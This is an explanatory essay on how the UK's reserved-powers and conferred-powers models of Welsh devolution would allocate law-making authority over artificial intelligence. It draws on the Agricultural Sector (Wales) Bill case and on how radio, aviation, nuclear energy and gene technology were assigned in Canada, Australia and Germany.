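# Reserved-powers and conferred-powers devolution as templates for dividing AI regulation

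## Two ways of dividing law-making power, and what AI adds

Devolution is the transfer of power from a central parliament and government to elected institutions in one part of a country. In the United Kingdom, three such institutions make law alongside the UK Parliament at Westminster: the Scottish Parliament, the Northern Ireland Assembly and the Senedd, or Welsh Parliament (called the National Assembly for Wales until May 2020). Each can pass Acts for its own territory on matters such as schools and hospitals. A legislature's legislative competence is the range of matters on which it can validly make law.

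McKay's *how devolution works*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, explains that the UK Parliament remains sovereign and can make or unmake law on any subject, devolved or not. The Sewel convention, a political rule, discourages it from legislating on devolved subjects without the devolved legislature's consent, but does not legally prevent it. Law Wales' *Wales Act 2017*, a page of the official guide to Welsh law, describes a further commitment, made in 2017, not to abolish the Senedd without the agreement of the people of Wales. On the orthodox view of sovereignty, a later Parliament could repeal even that. A UK statute that divided authority over artificial intelligence between the UK Parliament and the Senedd would therefore bind the Senedd, but the UK Parliament could still change it.

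### Listing what the centre gives, or what it keeps

A parliament that wants to share its law-making power has to specify which subjects each legislature controls. Under the conferred-powers model, the statute lists the subjects on which the sub-national legislature may legislate, and the centre keeps the rest. Under the reserved-powers model, the statute lists the subjects that the centre keeps (each entry is called a reservation), and the sub-national legislature may legislate on everything else, within stated limits.

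Suppose the politicians of a small country have only two subjects in mind, and agree that the region should run health and the centre should run defence. Their list would contain only "health" if they chose conferred powers, or only "defence" if they chose reserved powers. Either way, the region would get health and the centre would get defence, and for some years nobody could tell from the results which model the country had chosen.

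Then a company starts seeding clouds to make rain for farmers. Cloud seeding is neither health nor defence. Under the conferred list, the region cannot regulate it because the region has power only over health, and the centre can regulate the business or leave it alone. Under the reserved list, the region can regulate it from the first day because only defence is reserved to the centre. The outcomes differ because of the default rule, which determines which level of government has power over a subject that no list mentions.

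In practice, people will argue that a subject falls under a listed entry before they concede that it is on no list. A regional minister with the conferred list might say that chemicals in rainwater are a health matter, and a general with the reserved list might say that anything that changes the weather is a defence matter. The broader the entries, the less often the default for unlisted subjects applies.

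Real lists also have exceptions. In Wales, an exception in the old list took power away from the Assembly, while an exception in the present list gives power back to the Senedd. For example, the old list gave the Assembly power over transport but excluded aviation, apart from financial assistance to airlines and airports. The present list reserves aviation but makes an exception for the same kind of financial assistance, so the Welsh legislature has had power over that assistance under both lists.

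### How Wales came to use both models

Wales is a useful case because its legislature has worked under both models, with the same central parliament above it. Wales before and after the 2018 change of model is a closer comparison than two different countries, though an imperfect one, because the change also brought new restrictions on what Welsh Acts can do.

When the Assembly began in 1999, it could not make primary legislation (Acts or their equivalent), only secondary legislation, the detailed rules that an existing Act authorises. Cooke, Hayman and colleagues (2024) point out in *25 years of Welsh law-making* that before the Assembly could pursue a policy, it had to find a power in a UK Act that covered it. It still made noticeable changes this way. For instance, a 2004 order dropped the SATs tests that pupils took in their last year of primary school.

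The Government of Wales Act 2006 introduced a limited form of primary law, the Assembly Measure. The Act listed 20 policy "fields", but the Assembly could legislate only on particular "matters" within them, and adding a matter took an order that the Assembly and both Houses of Parliament had to approve. This procedure ended after a referendum in 2011, and the Assembly could then pass Acts on all the subjects in Schedule 7 to the 2006 Act, which was the conferred list. According to the Senedd's *Schedule 7* (2020), the list had 20 subject headings when it came into use in May 2011 and 21 from December 2014, when taxation was added to subjects such as agriculture, education, health and housing.

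Wales moved to reserved powers on 1 April 2018. (The Senedd's page gives the old list's last day as 1 April 2017, but the official annotation to the statute has the 2018 date.) The Wales Act 2017 replaced Schedule 7 with Schedule 7A, which lists the reserved matters, and Schedule 7B, which sets further limits on Welsh Acts. Two commissions had recommended the change, and its supporters hoped for greater certainty and fewer Supreme Court cases. Cooke and colleagues report that the Welsh and UK governments have nevertheless continued to disagree about competence.

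According to Law Wales, the switch changed little in practice because the new list largely reproduces the old division. That seems fair for subjects the drafters had already thought about, such as aviation, but it is much less obvious for a subject that neither set of drafters considered.

The line between reserved and devolved powers is also still contested. Groves (2026), in *Senedd backs calls for further devolution of rail, justice and Crown Estate*, reports that on 1 December 2026 the Senedd voted by 50 to 32 for more powers over rail, justice, policing and the Crown Estate. Schedule 7A currently reserves railway services, courts, policing and the management of the Crown Estate.

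Scotland has had a reserved-powers model from the start, under the Scotland Act 1998, so it doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison of the two models. Northern Ireland has a three-way version. Its Assembly can legislate freely on "transferred" matters, needs a UK minister's consent to legislate on "reserved" ones, and has almost no power over "excepted" ones.

### Four things an AI law can regulate

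Health and defence are fairly easy to tell apart, but artificial intelligence is not a subject in quite the same sense. *Generative AI* (Debus, 2024), a briefing for the Senedd, explains that most recent systems rest on large "general-purpose models", which can be adapted to many domains. A rule about such a technology can touch several legal subjects at once, so it helps to ask what the rule is meant to control before asking who may make it. There are at least four possibilities.

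A law may regulate the developer of a model, for example by requiring it to test the model before release, report serious incidents, or protect the model from theft. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These duties apply whatever anyone later does with the model, which makes them hard to classify as health or education law. Some ministers doubt that a national law of this kind would achieve much. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away, Business Secretary says*, reports Jonathan Reynolds's view that domestic legislation cannot put the brakes on the most advanced AI. Westminster's legal power to pass such a law is not in question.

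A law may instead regulate a product or service. The duty then falls on the business that brings it to market, which is often not the business that trained the model. The seller may have to make sure the product is safe, describe it honestly, and pay for the harm it causes. Much of this is ordinary consumer law, which can apply to chatbots even if it doesn't mention them.

A rule may instead target the use of AI in a sector. A rule about software that reads hospital scans could cover public and private hospitals alike, wherever the software came from. The UK Government has tended to favour this approach. In July 2025 its technology minister said in a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Clark, 2025). Senedd Research's *To boldly go* (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act places obligations on both developers and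 "deployers", the people and organisations that use a system.

Finally, a law may regulate a public body's own use of AI. It might require a council to publish a register of its automated tools, or to keep a human in charge of certain decisions. Such a rule binds the council because it is a public body, whether it is dealing with housing or parking fines. A rule like this would already have plenty to cover in Wales. The Welsh Government's AI plan of November 2025 describes AI helping with diagnosis in the NHS, personalised learning in schools and automation in local government. The foreword to the Welsh Government's *AI Cymru* records that the government has also worked with the Workforce Partnership Council on ethical guidance for AI in public sector workplaces.

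Some general duties also apply to this kind of use. Since March 2021, Welsh public bodies making strategic decisions have had to consider how to reduce unequal outcomes caused by socio-economic disadvantage. Debus observes that they therefore need to ask whether using generative AI would reduce or worsen those inequalities.

All four kinds of law can apply to the same system. Suppose that a council-run secondary school in Swansea pays for a chatbot that helps pupils with their homework. A laboratory in California trained the underlying model. A firm in Manchester built a tutoring app on top of it and sold the school a subscription. Now suppose that the following rules are all in force:

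- The laboratory must test its models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them.
- The Manchester firm must meet a safety standard for any app that it sells for use by children.
- No school, state or independent, may let pupils under 13 use a chatbot for schoolwork.
- Every public body must assess an AI system for bias before buying it, and publish the result.

A single question about volcanoes from one pupil involves all of these. If the chatbot gives her harmful advice, investigators could ask whether the laboratory tested the model properly, whether the app was safe when the firm sold it, whether a child of her age should have had access to it, and whether the school carried out its assessment. They might find the firm at fault but not the school, or the reverse.

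The rule about pupils' ages is plausible. *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (Tes, November 2026) reports the view of Paul Waugh, a UK minister. But education is devolved in Wales, and the Welsh Government can draw on a review by Estyn, the Welsh schools inspectorate, which makes recommendations on how AI can support teaching and learning. The UK and Welsh governments could well reach different conclusions about the same classroom chatbot.

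The four objects do not correspond neatly to entries on either Welsh list. Data protection law, for instance, could apply to the laboratory, the app firm and the school at once, because all three may handle personal data in the pupil's messages. Knowing whom a rule binds helps, but competence to make the rule still depends on which listed subjects it relates to, and determining that requires a separate legal test.

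### Neither list has an entry for artificial intelligence

Schedule 7 had no entry for artificial intelligence, algorithms or automated decisions, either among the subjects it conferred or among the exceptions to them. The closest wording was in the exceptions to economic development, which included internet services, electronic encryption, and product standards, safety and liability. This is true of the Senedd's copy of the list. The official text of the *Government of Wales Act 2006*, as it stood on 31 January 2017, matches that copy on the subjects where one might expect to find AI, such as economic development, education and health.

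None of the 200 numbered paragraphs in Schedule 7A to the *Government of Wales Act 2006* is an entry for AI either, in the text incorporating all changes known to be in force by 26 August 2026. Several reservations cover related subjects: the use of surveillance systems, product safety and liability, internet services, the protection of personal data, and equal opportunities. The drafters were willing to name particular technologies when they had them in mind, such as hovercraft, which have their own paragraph.

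People in Wales nonetheless often describe AI as reserved. In April 2024 the Welsh economy secretary said in answer to a written question that "AI Regulation is a reserved matter" (Miles, 2024). The Learned Society of Wales (2025) said the same a year later, but added that AI has many implications for devolved areas.

The statement is wrong as a description of Schedule 7A, but it seems more accurate as an answer to the question Miles was addressing, about AI in the workplace. Employment rights and duties are a reserved matter, so a Welsh law on how employers may use AI to manage their staff would probably run into that reservation. Other laws about AI would not necessarily run into one. In 2024 some Members of the Senedd tried to legislate on AI by tabling amendments to a Welsh elections bill that would have made its use in Senedd election material more transparent. The amendments failed,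 but Senedd Research records that the Counsel General, the Welsh Government's law officer, accepted that they raised "significant issues".

Debus, writing three months after Miles's answer, was more cautious. She concluded that it was "not clear" what devolved competence over AI legislation would look like, because data protection is reserved, health and education are devolved, and a general-purpose system may be used in all three. She also repeated a warning from Roberts and colleagues that either side could provoke a dispute. A devolved legislature might pass an AI law that the UK challenges for intruding on reserved matters, or Westminster might legislate on AI in a devolved area without asking for consent.

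## Choosing who holds subjects that no list mentions

Because neither Welsh list has an entry for AI, a lot depends on the default rule for unlisted subjects. The Assembly could legislate only on the subjects conferred on it, apart from listed exceptions, whereas the Senedd can now legislate on anything that is not reserved, including the exceptions to the reservations.

The official explanatory notes to the Wales Act 2017 describe a carve-out, which takes back part of an exception. The present list reserves railway services, with an exception for financial assistance to them, but a carve-out keeps assistance for carrying goods reserved. The Senedd can therefore legislate on subsidies for passenger trains but not for freight. Avoiding the reserved matters is only one of five tests that a Welsh Act must pass.

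Thomas Watkin, a former head of the Welsh Government's legislative drafters, gave evidence to the Silk Commission, which reviewed Welsh devolution and published its conclusions in *Empowerment and Responsibility* (2014). He argued that a statute can set out either x or everything that is not x, with logically the same result. On that reasoning, the choice of model hardly seems to matter, though he thought that broad devolution would be simpler to write as a list of what the centre keeps, and narrow devolution as a list of what it gives away.

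Watkin's equivalence holds for subjects that everyone can name in advance, but it fails for something like cloud seeding, because nobody can put a subject on the "not x" list before anyone has thought of it. This is why people usually expect an unlisted subject to belong to the centre under conferred powers and to the sub-national legislature under reserved powers.

That expectation is only half right, because many laws have two subjects. A law on farm workers' pay concerns both farming and employment. Schedule 7 conferred agriculture, but it neither conferred employment nor named it as an exception. Lawyers came to call subjects omitted in this way "silent subjects", and in 2014 the UK Supreme Court had to decide how one affected a Welsh bill.

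### The farm wages case

The Corn Production Act 1917 set up an Agricultural Wages Board to fix a minimum wage for farm workers. Other industries had similar bodies until Parliament abolished the last of them in 1993. The agricultural board for England and Wales made its final order in July 2012, and Parliament abolished it in 2013. The UK department responsible had presented abolition as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of employment law on business.

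Welsh ministers wanted to keep regulating farm wages. Their consultation paper described an industry of mainly small employers that used 84% of the land in Wales. Of the 58,400 people engaged in it, 13,300 were agricultural workers. According to Law Wales' *Agricultural Sector (Wales) Act 2014*, the Welsh Government introduced an emergency bill on 8 July 2013, and the Assembly passed it nine days later.

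The bill created a panel to draft orders on minimum pay, holidays and other conditions for farm workers, and gave Welsh ministers the power to make them. The orders could not cover pensions, presumably because occupational pensions were an exception in the old list, *Schedule 7 Acts of the Assembly* (2006).

Before the bill could become law, the Attorney General, the UK Government's chief law officer, referred it to the Supreme Court. He argued that the bill was really about employment and industrial relations, which Parliament had not devolved. UK employment law set common minimum standards, he said, so that no employer could gain an advantage by choosing one part of the country over another. He also pointed out that the earlier stages of Welsh devolution had not given the Assembly the power to set farm wages.

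In *Agricultural Sector (Wales) Bill* (2014), Reed and Thomas wrote the judgment for all five justices, who upheld the bill. They reasoned that each entry in Schedule 7 marked out a field for legislation, so "agriculture" had to cover farming as an industry, including its business side. A dictionary would confine the word to cultivating the soil and rearing animals.

The judges next asked what the bill was for, because the 2006 Act required the courts to decide what a provision "relates to" by looking at its purpose, taking its effect into account. The consultation documents showed that ministers wanted to support and protect Welsh farming, and the bill's contents fitted that aim, so the bill related to agriculture.

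The judges accepted part of the Attorney General's argument about employment. They agreed that the bill could produce a patchwork of rules across the labour market and could reasonably be classified as employment law. But they noted that Scotland's list reserves employment by name. Schedule 7 mentioned only a few particular aspects of it, such as pensions. There would have been little need for an exception about pensions if all of employment had already been off limits.

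The remaining question was whether a subject the Act did not mention could take a bill outside competence when the bill also related to a conferred subject. The Attorney General wanted the Court to identify the bill's "real" purpose. Reed and Thomas refused, because that would have added an exception for employment that Parliament had not enacted. Under their rule, a bill is within competence if it fairly and realistically relates to a conferred subject, falls within no exception and respects the Act's other limits. This holds even when the bill could also be classified under a subject that was never devolved.

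The bill was within the Assembly's powers because it was connected with agriculture and because those powers did not explicitly exclude agricultural wages. *How Not to do Devolution* (Moon and Evans, 2017) explains the result by the second condition alone. A Welsh minimum wage for every industry would not have been explicitly excluded either, but it would have been much harder to defend because it had no obvious conferred subject to rest on. The judges also declined to rank the bill's two subjects. *The Wales Act*, Kellam's comment for the Institute for Government, therefore overstates the test when it takes the ruling to require that a bill's main purpose relate to a conferred matter.

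They also thought the problem would seldom arise, because Schedule 7 contained so many exceptions. That was a fair prediction about subjects familiar in 2006, but it is less reassuring for a technology that arrives after drafting ends, since no exception will mention it by name.

### Regulating a technology through a sector, or on its own

After the judgment, it makes more sense to apply the default rule to laws than to subjects. The table does this for three kinds of law, assuming each passes all the other tests. It uses education as the familiar subject because the old list conferred it and the present one does not reserve it.

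| What the law relates to | Conferred powers (old list) | Reserved powers (present list) |
|---|---|---|
| Only a new subject that the list does not mention | Outside competence | Within competence |
| Education and a new subject that the list does not mention | Within competence | Within competence |
| Education and a subject that the list keeps at the centre by name | Outside competence | Outside competence |

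The two devolution models produce different results only for a law that concerns the new subject and nothing else. Under conferred powers, a sub-national legislature can regulate a new technology's use in a sector it already controls, but it cannot regulate the technology in general. Under reserved powers, it can do either, unless the law falls within a reservation.

In the Swansea school example, the ban on pupils under 13 using chatbots for schoolwork relates to education, so the Assembly could have defended it under the old list even if lawyers also called it AI regulation. The example's duty on laboratories to test their models before release would have been harder to defend. The closest conferred subject was probably the promotion of business and competitiveness, which is a strained description of a safety test, and the exceptions listed beside it included product safety and internet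 services.

Under the present list, the Senedd does not have to find a heading that covers the testing duty. Anyone who thinks the duty is outside the Senedd's competence has to identify a reservation that it relates to. Product safety is an obvious candidate, so the default rule doesn't settle the matter.

A region with conferred powers would therefore tend to make its AI law sector by sector. It might have one set of rules for schools and another for hospitals, but none for uses of AI that fall outside every conferred subject. Ministers who wanted to fill the gaps would be tempted to describe a general rule as a health or education rule, and a court would have to look at the rule's purpose to decide whether the description was honest.

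A central government that wants to keep all AI regulation for itself has to mention AI explicitly under either model. Under reserved powers, it has to write a reservation for AI. Under conferred powers, the general law on AI stays at the centre by default, but the government still has to write an exception for AI to stop the region from regulating it through powers over schools, hospitals and farms.

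### Why Wales gave up conferred powers

Wales could have had reserved powers under the 2006 Act. The Richard Commission recommended them in 2004, but the Secretary of State for Wales and the First Minister argued against them in 2005. They said Wales was to have fairly narrow powers, so a list of what it had would be shorter than a list of what it lacked. They also worried that Wales might become a separate legal jurisdiction by accident. Preventing that under reserved powers would have meant reserving the basic principles of the legal system that Wales shares with England, which the two ministers thought would be very complex and perhaps impossible.

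By the time the Silk Commission took evidence, almost everyone who raised the question wanted reserved powers. The Welsh Government complained that its lawyers spent much of their time on possible arguments about whether a bill related to an undefined subject. The exceptions added to the work because an exception under one heading of Schedule 7 applied to every other heading, so drafters had to check the whole list. Academics at Swansea University gave the example of coal-mining subsidence, which appeared under economic development but could as easily have appeared under another heading.

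Alan Trench, a specialist in devolution, argued more narrowly that people defending a law under conferred powers must find the power that allows it, whereas under reserved powers the people attacking it must find the reservation that forbids it. He expected this to make competence more certain "at the margin", where a law only just touches a forbidden subject. *Delivering a Reserved Powers Model of Devolution for Wales* (2015), which Trench later drafted for the Wales Governance Centre and the Constitution Unit, repeats the point and adds that courts would have to read the restrictions more narrowly.

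*Empowerment and Responsibility* also deals with subjects that nobody has foreseen. Some people saw the change in who holds them by default as a reason to keep conferred powers, and others saw it as a reason to abandon them, so the commissioners did not count it in favour of either side. That seems logically right, though for AI this default may be the most important difference between the models.

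Some evidence to the commission suggested that Wales might lose something by switching to reserved powers. One argument was that courts might read a conferred subject generously, letting the Assembly do more within it than a list of strict reservations would allow. The Equality and Human Rights Commission in Wales gave the example of equality standards, which the Welsh Government had built into the rules for devolved services. The Scottish Government could not do the same because Scotland's list reserved equality. The Supreme Court's judgment on farm wages, a few months after the commission's report, supported this argument.

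The UK Government changed its mind during the same period. It told the commission that the existing arrangements worked well, and in June 2013 the Secretary of State for Wales defended conferred powers as suited to the country's history and geography. By February 2015 the government had accepted reserved powers, which it said would be more coherent and stable. Kellam says one aim of the change was to remove silent subjects, and quotes a later Secretary of State, Alun Cairns, who wanted to end "the constant squabbles over where powers lie".

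### How the new list filled the silences

A government that moves to reserved powers must list every subject it wants to keep, including those it used to keep by not mentioning them. This explains some of the stranger entries in Schedule 7A to the *Government of Wales Act 2006*, which reserves deep sea bed mining, activities connected with Antarctica and the date of Easter. It also partly explains the list's length. Critics often mention its 200 paragraphs, but there are fewer reservations than that because some paragraphs limit or interpret others.

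Other entries took away powers that the Assembly had been able to use. The Senedd gives employment, immigration and defence of the realm as examples of former silent subjects that the list now expressly reserves. The Assembly had little prospect of legislating on defence through a conferred subject, but it had already legislated on employment that way.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee identified this consequence while the Wales Bill was still before Parliament. Elliott and Tierney (2016), the committee's legal advisers, set out its reasoning in *House of Lords Constitution Committee reports on Wales Bill*. Under the old list, an Assembly bill that related to both a conferred subject and one the list did not mention was within competence. Once the unmentioned subject became a reserved matter, a bill that related to it would be outside competence, whatever else it related to. The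 committee concluded that the Wales Bill "in effect reverses this judgment" and would reduce the Assembly's powers in some respects. In the table above, such a law moves from the middle row to the bottom one.

The drafters protected the result of the farm wages case. The reservation for employment has one exception, for the subject-matter of the Agricultural Sector (Wales) Act 2014, so the Senedd can still legislate on farm wages but cannot use the case's reasoning for another industry.

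Suppose that Welsh ministers wanted to stop home-care companies from letting software set their workers' shifts, because rushed visits were harming the people receiving care. The old list conferred power over social care, including care standards, and did not mention employment, so ministers could have relied on the farm wages judgment. Under the present list of reserved matters, the law would fail if a court found that it related to employment rights as well as to care. Wales may therefore have had more power to pass this law under the conferred-powers model, even though that model is supposed to favour the centre.

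The Welsh Government took the risk of losing powers seriously. Kellam reports that it advanced its bill on a minimum price for alcohol far enough before April 2018 to avoid a challenge under the new rules.

Critics also objected to how the UK Government chose the reservations. The Wales Governance Centre at Cardiff University and the Constitution Unit at University College London had hoped to draft a model list themselves, but gave up because too many policy questions had to be settled first. In their view, a sound list of reservations could not be produced by working backwards from the powers Wales already had, which is more or less what Watkin's "not x" would involve. They found that the government's outline list lacked "any principled justification" and included many reservations with no parallel in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

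That verdict concerned an outline from February 2015, and the government revised its proposals before they became law. But in October 2016 the Lords committee reached a similar conclusion about the Bill, finding no clear rationale for the scope of the powers. One likely reason, which Elliott and Tierney mention, is that the Wales Office, the UK department that handles relations with Wales, began the list by asking other departments what they believed to be reserved. A department has little reason to leave anything out of its answer, and its officials can only name subjects they already know about.

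The legislation improved between drafts. Moon and Evans's longer article, *Welsh devolution and the problem of legislative competence*, compares the 2006 Act with the draft Bill of 2015 and the Bill of 2016. In their shorter account, they say that the draft would have made the boundary clearer but given the Assembly more requirements to meet. They judge the final Act better than conferred powers, though not enough to end all disagreement. Senedd Research's *Not a “lasting and durable settlement”* (2016) records that the Assembly's own constitutional committee welcomed the move to reserved powers but did not expect this version of them to last.

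Moon and Evans also question whether clarity depends on reserved powers. Between 2007 and 2011, when the Assembly had to obtain its powers one matter at a time, the two governments settled their disagreements before anyone drafted a law. The procedure was slow and opaque, and Moon and Evans do not want it back, but it left less doubt about what the Assembly could do than the broad conferred subjects that replaced it.

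Local Government Lawyer's *Wales Bill lacks clarity and risks causing future litigation, peers warn* reports that Lord Lang, the Lords committee's Conservative chair, thought such an extensive list, combined with complex and vague legal tests, would send more disputes to court. The UK Government's Wales Office replied that the "whole purpose" of the Bill was to make it much clearer which powers belonged to Cardiff and which to Westminster.

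The Wales Office has a point about employment. A lawyer can now look up paragraph 141 to find out whether the Senedd can legislate on employment rights, a question that in 2013 took a Supreme Court case to answer. But the reply does not address the complaint that the Senedd lost power in the process, and it is less convincing for AI, which has no such paragraph.

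## How earlier unforeseen technologies were assigned

Radio, aircraft, nuclear power and gene editing all arrived after legal texts had divided law-making power, so their history gives some idea of how each design handles a subject its drafters did not foresee.

Most of the cases come from three federations, whose constitutions need to be described in the terms used for Wales. Australia's Constitution, in force since 1901, lists the subjects on which the national government (the Commonwealth) may legislate and leaves everything else to the states. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 follows the same principle for its states, the Länder. Both resemble the reserved-powers model.

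Section 92 of Canada's British North America Act 1867 lists the provinces' subjects. Section 91 gives the national Parliament its own list, plus a general power over any matter outside the provinces' list. An unforeseen subject should therefore go to the national Parliament, as it would under conferred powers. In practice the provinces could claim almost any subject, because their list included "Property and Civil Rights" and all matters of a merely local or private nature.

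### Radio

The Canadian government asked the Supreme Court whether Parliament could regulate all radio communication, including the type, use and location of equipment. Three of the five judges thought it could, and the other two thought the provinces had some of that authority. Quebec appealed to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, which ruled for the national Parliament in February 1932. *Documents of Canadian Broadcasting* (Bird, 1988) reprints Viscount Dunedin's judgment.

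Dunedin gave two main reasons, the first of which relied on the default rule. Canada had signed an international radio convention in Washington in 1927 in its own name. Section 132 of the 1867 Act dealt with carrying out treaties, but it covered only those that Britain made for the whole Empire, since nobody in 1867 had imagined Canada making its own. Neither list mentioned such agreements, so laws to carry them out fell under Parliament's general power.

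Quebec had proposed dividing the convention clause by clause, with Parliament getting each clause that matched one of its listed subjects, such as shipping, and the provinces getting the rest. Dunedin rejected this because Canada as a whole had to answer to other countries for the convention, and only Parliament could pass a law binding everyone in Canada.

Dunedin's other reason came from the provinces' list of powers, which covered local works but excluded "Telegraphs" and other undertakings that connected one province with another. He found in the Oxford Dictionary that "telegraph" originally meant any apparatus for sending messages to a distance, which was wide enough to include radio.

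Quebec then argued that it should at least keep jurisdiction over receivers. It conceded that a badly used transmitter could interfere with another country's wavelengths, but said that a radio set in someone's home disturbed only a small area. Dunedin answered that a receiver is useless without a transmitter, and he treated the two as one system. Three months later, the Prime Minister, R. B. Bennett, asked the House of Commons to approve a public broadcasting service.

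Australia reached the same result from the opposite default. Its Constitution gave the Commonwealth power over "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". In September 1934, inspectors found an unlicensed radio at Dulcie Williams's Sydney home, and a magistrate fined her £1. She argued in the High Court of Australia that the Commonwealth had no power over broadcasting, in *The King against Brislan; Ex parte Williams* (1935).

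Her barrister pointed out that the post, the telegraph and the telephone let two people exchange private messages. A radio listener cannot reply, and anyone with a set can listen in. The Chief Justice, John Latham, thought these differences didn't matter because the listed services and broadcasting all had the same function, communication at a distance. He held that broadcasting was a telephonic service or, failing that, a "like" one. Five of the six judges upheld the law, and Owen Dixon dissented.

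Latham added that if somebody discovered a new form of communication, it too might count as a like service. In effect, the drafters had given the Commonwealth power over a class of technologies, including ones not yet invented. But he said that although the post office used horses, cars and aeroplanes, a power over postal services could not reasonably include a general power over horses.

For Wales, Schedule 7A reserves "internet services", a phrase that a court could extend to cover an online chatbot, much as Dunedin extended "telegraphs" to cover radio.

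### Aviation

Canada and Australia both had to deal with aircraft in the same period, and both had joined the 1919 Paris convention on air navigation, but this time the results differed.

In the earliest case, Canada's *The Attorney-General Canada v The Attorney-General of Ontario and others*, usually called the Aeronautics Reference, the Privy Council gave the whole field of aviation to the national Parliament. The decision dates from October 1931, although lawyers often cite it as a 1932 case. The Privy Council relied mainly on section 132, which applied because the Paris convention was an Empire treaty. It also relied on some of Parliament's listed subjects and on the general power, and remarked that flying had become important enough to affect the whole country.

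Canada withdrew from the Paris convention in 1947 when it joined the newer Chicago convention, which was not an Empire treaty. A dispute over an airstrip then tested whether Parliament still controlled aviation.

Konrad Johannesson ran a charter service in northern Manitoba with small planes that landed on water in summer and on snow in winter. He needed a base near Winnipeg with level ground and a straight stretch of river, and found only one suitable site, in the municipality of West St Paul. Before he completed the purchase, the municipality banned aerodromes in that area, using a power that Manitoba had given its local councils in 1920.

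Manitoba defended the aerodrome ban as an ordinary zoning rule. In *Johannesson v. Rural Municipality of West St Paul* (1951), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down both the ban and the 31-year-old provincial law behind it. Justice Kerwin accepted that section 132 no longer supported national control, but held that aviation had become more than a provincial concern and so came under Parliament's general power. Justice Kellock reasoned that the siting of aerodromes was inseparable from flying as a whole, so the province had no power over it even where Parliament had not legislated.

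Parliament's general power did not cover every subject on which Canada signed a treaty. In 1937 the Privy Council held that Parliament could not legislate on working conditions merely because Canada had agreed to international labour conventions. Kellock explained that the radio convention differed because it dealt with matters that were not on the provinces' list. On that reasoning, a Canadian treaty about AI in the workplace would not necessarily give Parliament the power to carry it out.

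Australia's Constitution came into force two years before the Wright brothers flew, and did not list aviation among the Commonwealth's powers. It did give the Commonwealth power over trade between states and over "external affairs". The Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion Number. 903*, a legal opinion written for the government, concluded that the controls the government wanted over aircraft went beyond the Commonwealth's powers. The author thought the Commonwealth needed either a constitutional amendment or a transfer of power from the states.

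The Australian government tried to get the states to transfer the power. Four of the six passed laws to do so, but only Tasmania brought its law into force. Meanwhile, an Act of 1920 had authorised national regulations to carry out the Paris convention and to control air navigation within Australia.

In September 1934, Henry Goya Henry, a pilot whose licence was under a fourteen-day suspension, made several short flights near Sydney's Mascot aerodrome, all within New South Wales. He appealed against his conviction, and the High Court of Australia ruled in his favour in *The King against Burgess; Ex parte Henry* (1936). The judges held that the Commonwealth had no general power over civil aviation but could carry out an international air navigation treaty under its power over external affairs. The regulations were invalid because they did not follow the treaty closely enough. Henry's barrister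 had listed differences ranging from pilots' medical examinations to the colours of signal flags.

According to the Australian Constitution Centre (2023), the Commonwealth also made the practical argument that one government had to regulate both local and interstate flights, because the planes share airspace and could crash into each other. The court replied that the Constitution distinguished between trade within a state and trade between states, and that judges could not override that distinction. The Chief Justice thought politicians would have to solve the problem by cooperating.

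The government instead asked voters to add "air navigation and aircraft" to the Commonwealth's list. *1937*, the Museum of Australian Democracy's history of the referendum, quotes the official argument for a yes vote, that it was "ludicrous" to divide control of something as mobile as an aeroplane. Opponents warned that national control of air transport would wreck the state railways, in which the public had invested more than £311 million. In March 1937, 53.56% of voters said yes. The amendment failed because it also needed a majority in most of the states, and the AEC, the national electoral commission, records majorities only in Victoria and Queensland.

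The government went back to the treaty and issued new regulations in 1937. Henry challenged those too, in the High Court of Australia's *The King against Poole and Another; Ex parte Henry [No. 2]* (1939). According to MoAD, the Commonwealth eventually regulated aviation without the amendment, through its external affairs power and with the help of air safety treaties.

The default rule seems to have mattered more for aviation than for radio in Canada and Australia. Both constitutions had wording about telegraphs or telephones that could be read to cover radio, but neither had comparable wording for aircraft. Canada could rely on a general power when its treaty argument expired, while Australia had no such power and had to keep its rules tied to a treaty. The comparison is imperfect because the two countries' treaty clauses also differed.

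### Nuclear energy and gene technology in Germany

Germany added nuclear energy to the Basic Law's list of federal powers, which had not included it in 1949. According to *Atomgesetz AtG* (Joost, 2015), some Länder passed their own provisional nuclear laws, as one would expect under a reserved-powers default.

In December 1956 the West German federal government sent parliament two bills together. The first, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Ergänzung des Grundgesetzes* (1956), would add nuclear energy to the subjects on which the federation could legislate. The second was the nuclear law the government wanted to pass under that power. The proposed entry covered producing and using nuclear energy, building and running the plants, protecting people from radiation, and disposing of radioactive waste, which would have been open to dispute if the entry had said only "nuclear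 energy".

The government also proposed letting the Länder administer federal nuclear law on the federation's behalf. The Länder would lose control over the rules but could still issue permits and carry out inspections. The federation got its new entry in 1959, ten years after the Basic Law. *Constitution and Laws*, a guide by the federal environment ministry (BMUV), dates the Atomic Energy Act to 23 December of that year. The entry has since moved to Article 73, which lists the subjects that belong to the federation alone, according to a later paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag.

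Germany's federal Genetic Engineering Act came into force in 1990, but the Basic Law had no entry for gene technology until it was amended in 1994. The Act must therefore have rested at first on older, more general powers.

Even an entry written for the technology needed interpreting. The state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged parts of the Act, including a public register of fields where farmers grow genetically modified crops. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the register in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) and ruled that the entry covers genetic engineering in humans, animals and plants.

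### Technologies on the Welsh lists

Wales has handled gene technology differently, dividing it by use. Both lists withhold power over human genetics, human embryology and xenotransplantation (transplanting animal organs or tissue into people). *Schedule 7 Acts of the Assembly* listed these as exceptions to health, and they are now reservations.

The drafters of the 2006 list named embryology and human genetics, but embryology was already familiar because doctors had been creating embryos outside the body since the 1970s. The drafters could not have known about CRISPR, a much easier method of editing genes that scientists developed in 2012. Their wording still covered it because "human genetics" describes a subject rather than a particular technique, so nobody had to amend the list to decide which parliament could regulate the editing of human embryos.

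Schedule 7 gave the Assembly power over "genetically modified organisms" by name, under the environment heading. Schedule 7A has no entry for them, so the Senedd now has power over them by default.

That default would be much less useful without exceptions to the reservations. Selling a modified seed involves product safety, product labelling and consumer protection, all of which the *Government of Wales Act 2006* now reserves. But each of those reservations has an exception for food, farm produce, animals and seeds. The reservation for imports and exports has a similar exception that lets the Senedd control the movement of plants and animals into and out of Wales to protect health or the environment. No such exception would cover a Welsh law on the safety of an AI product.

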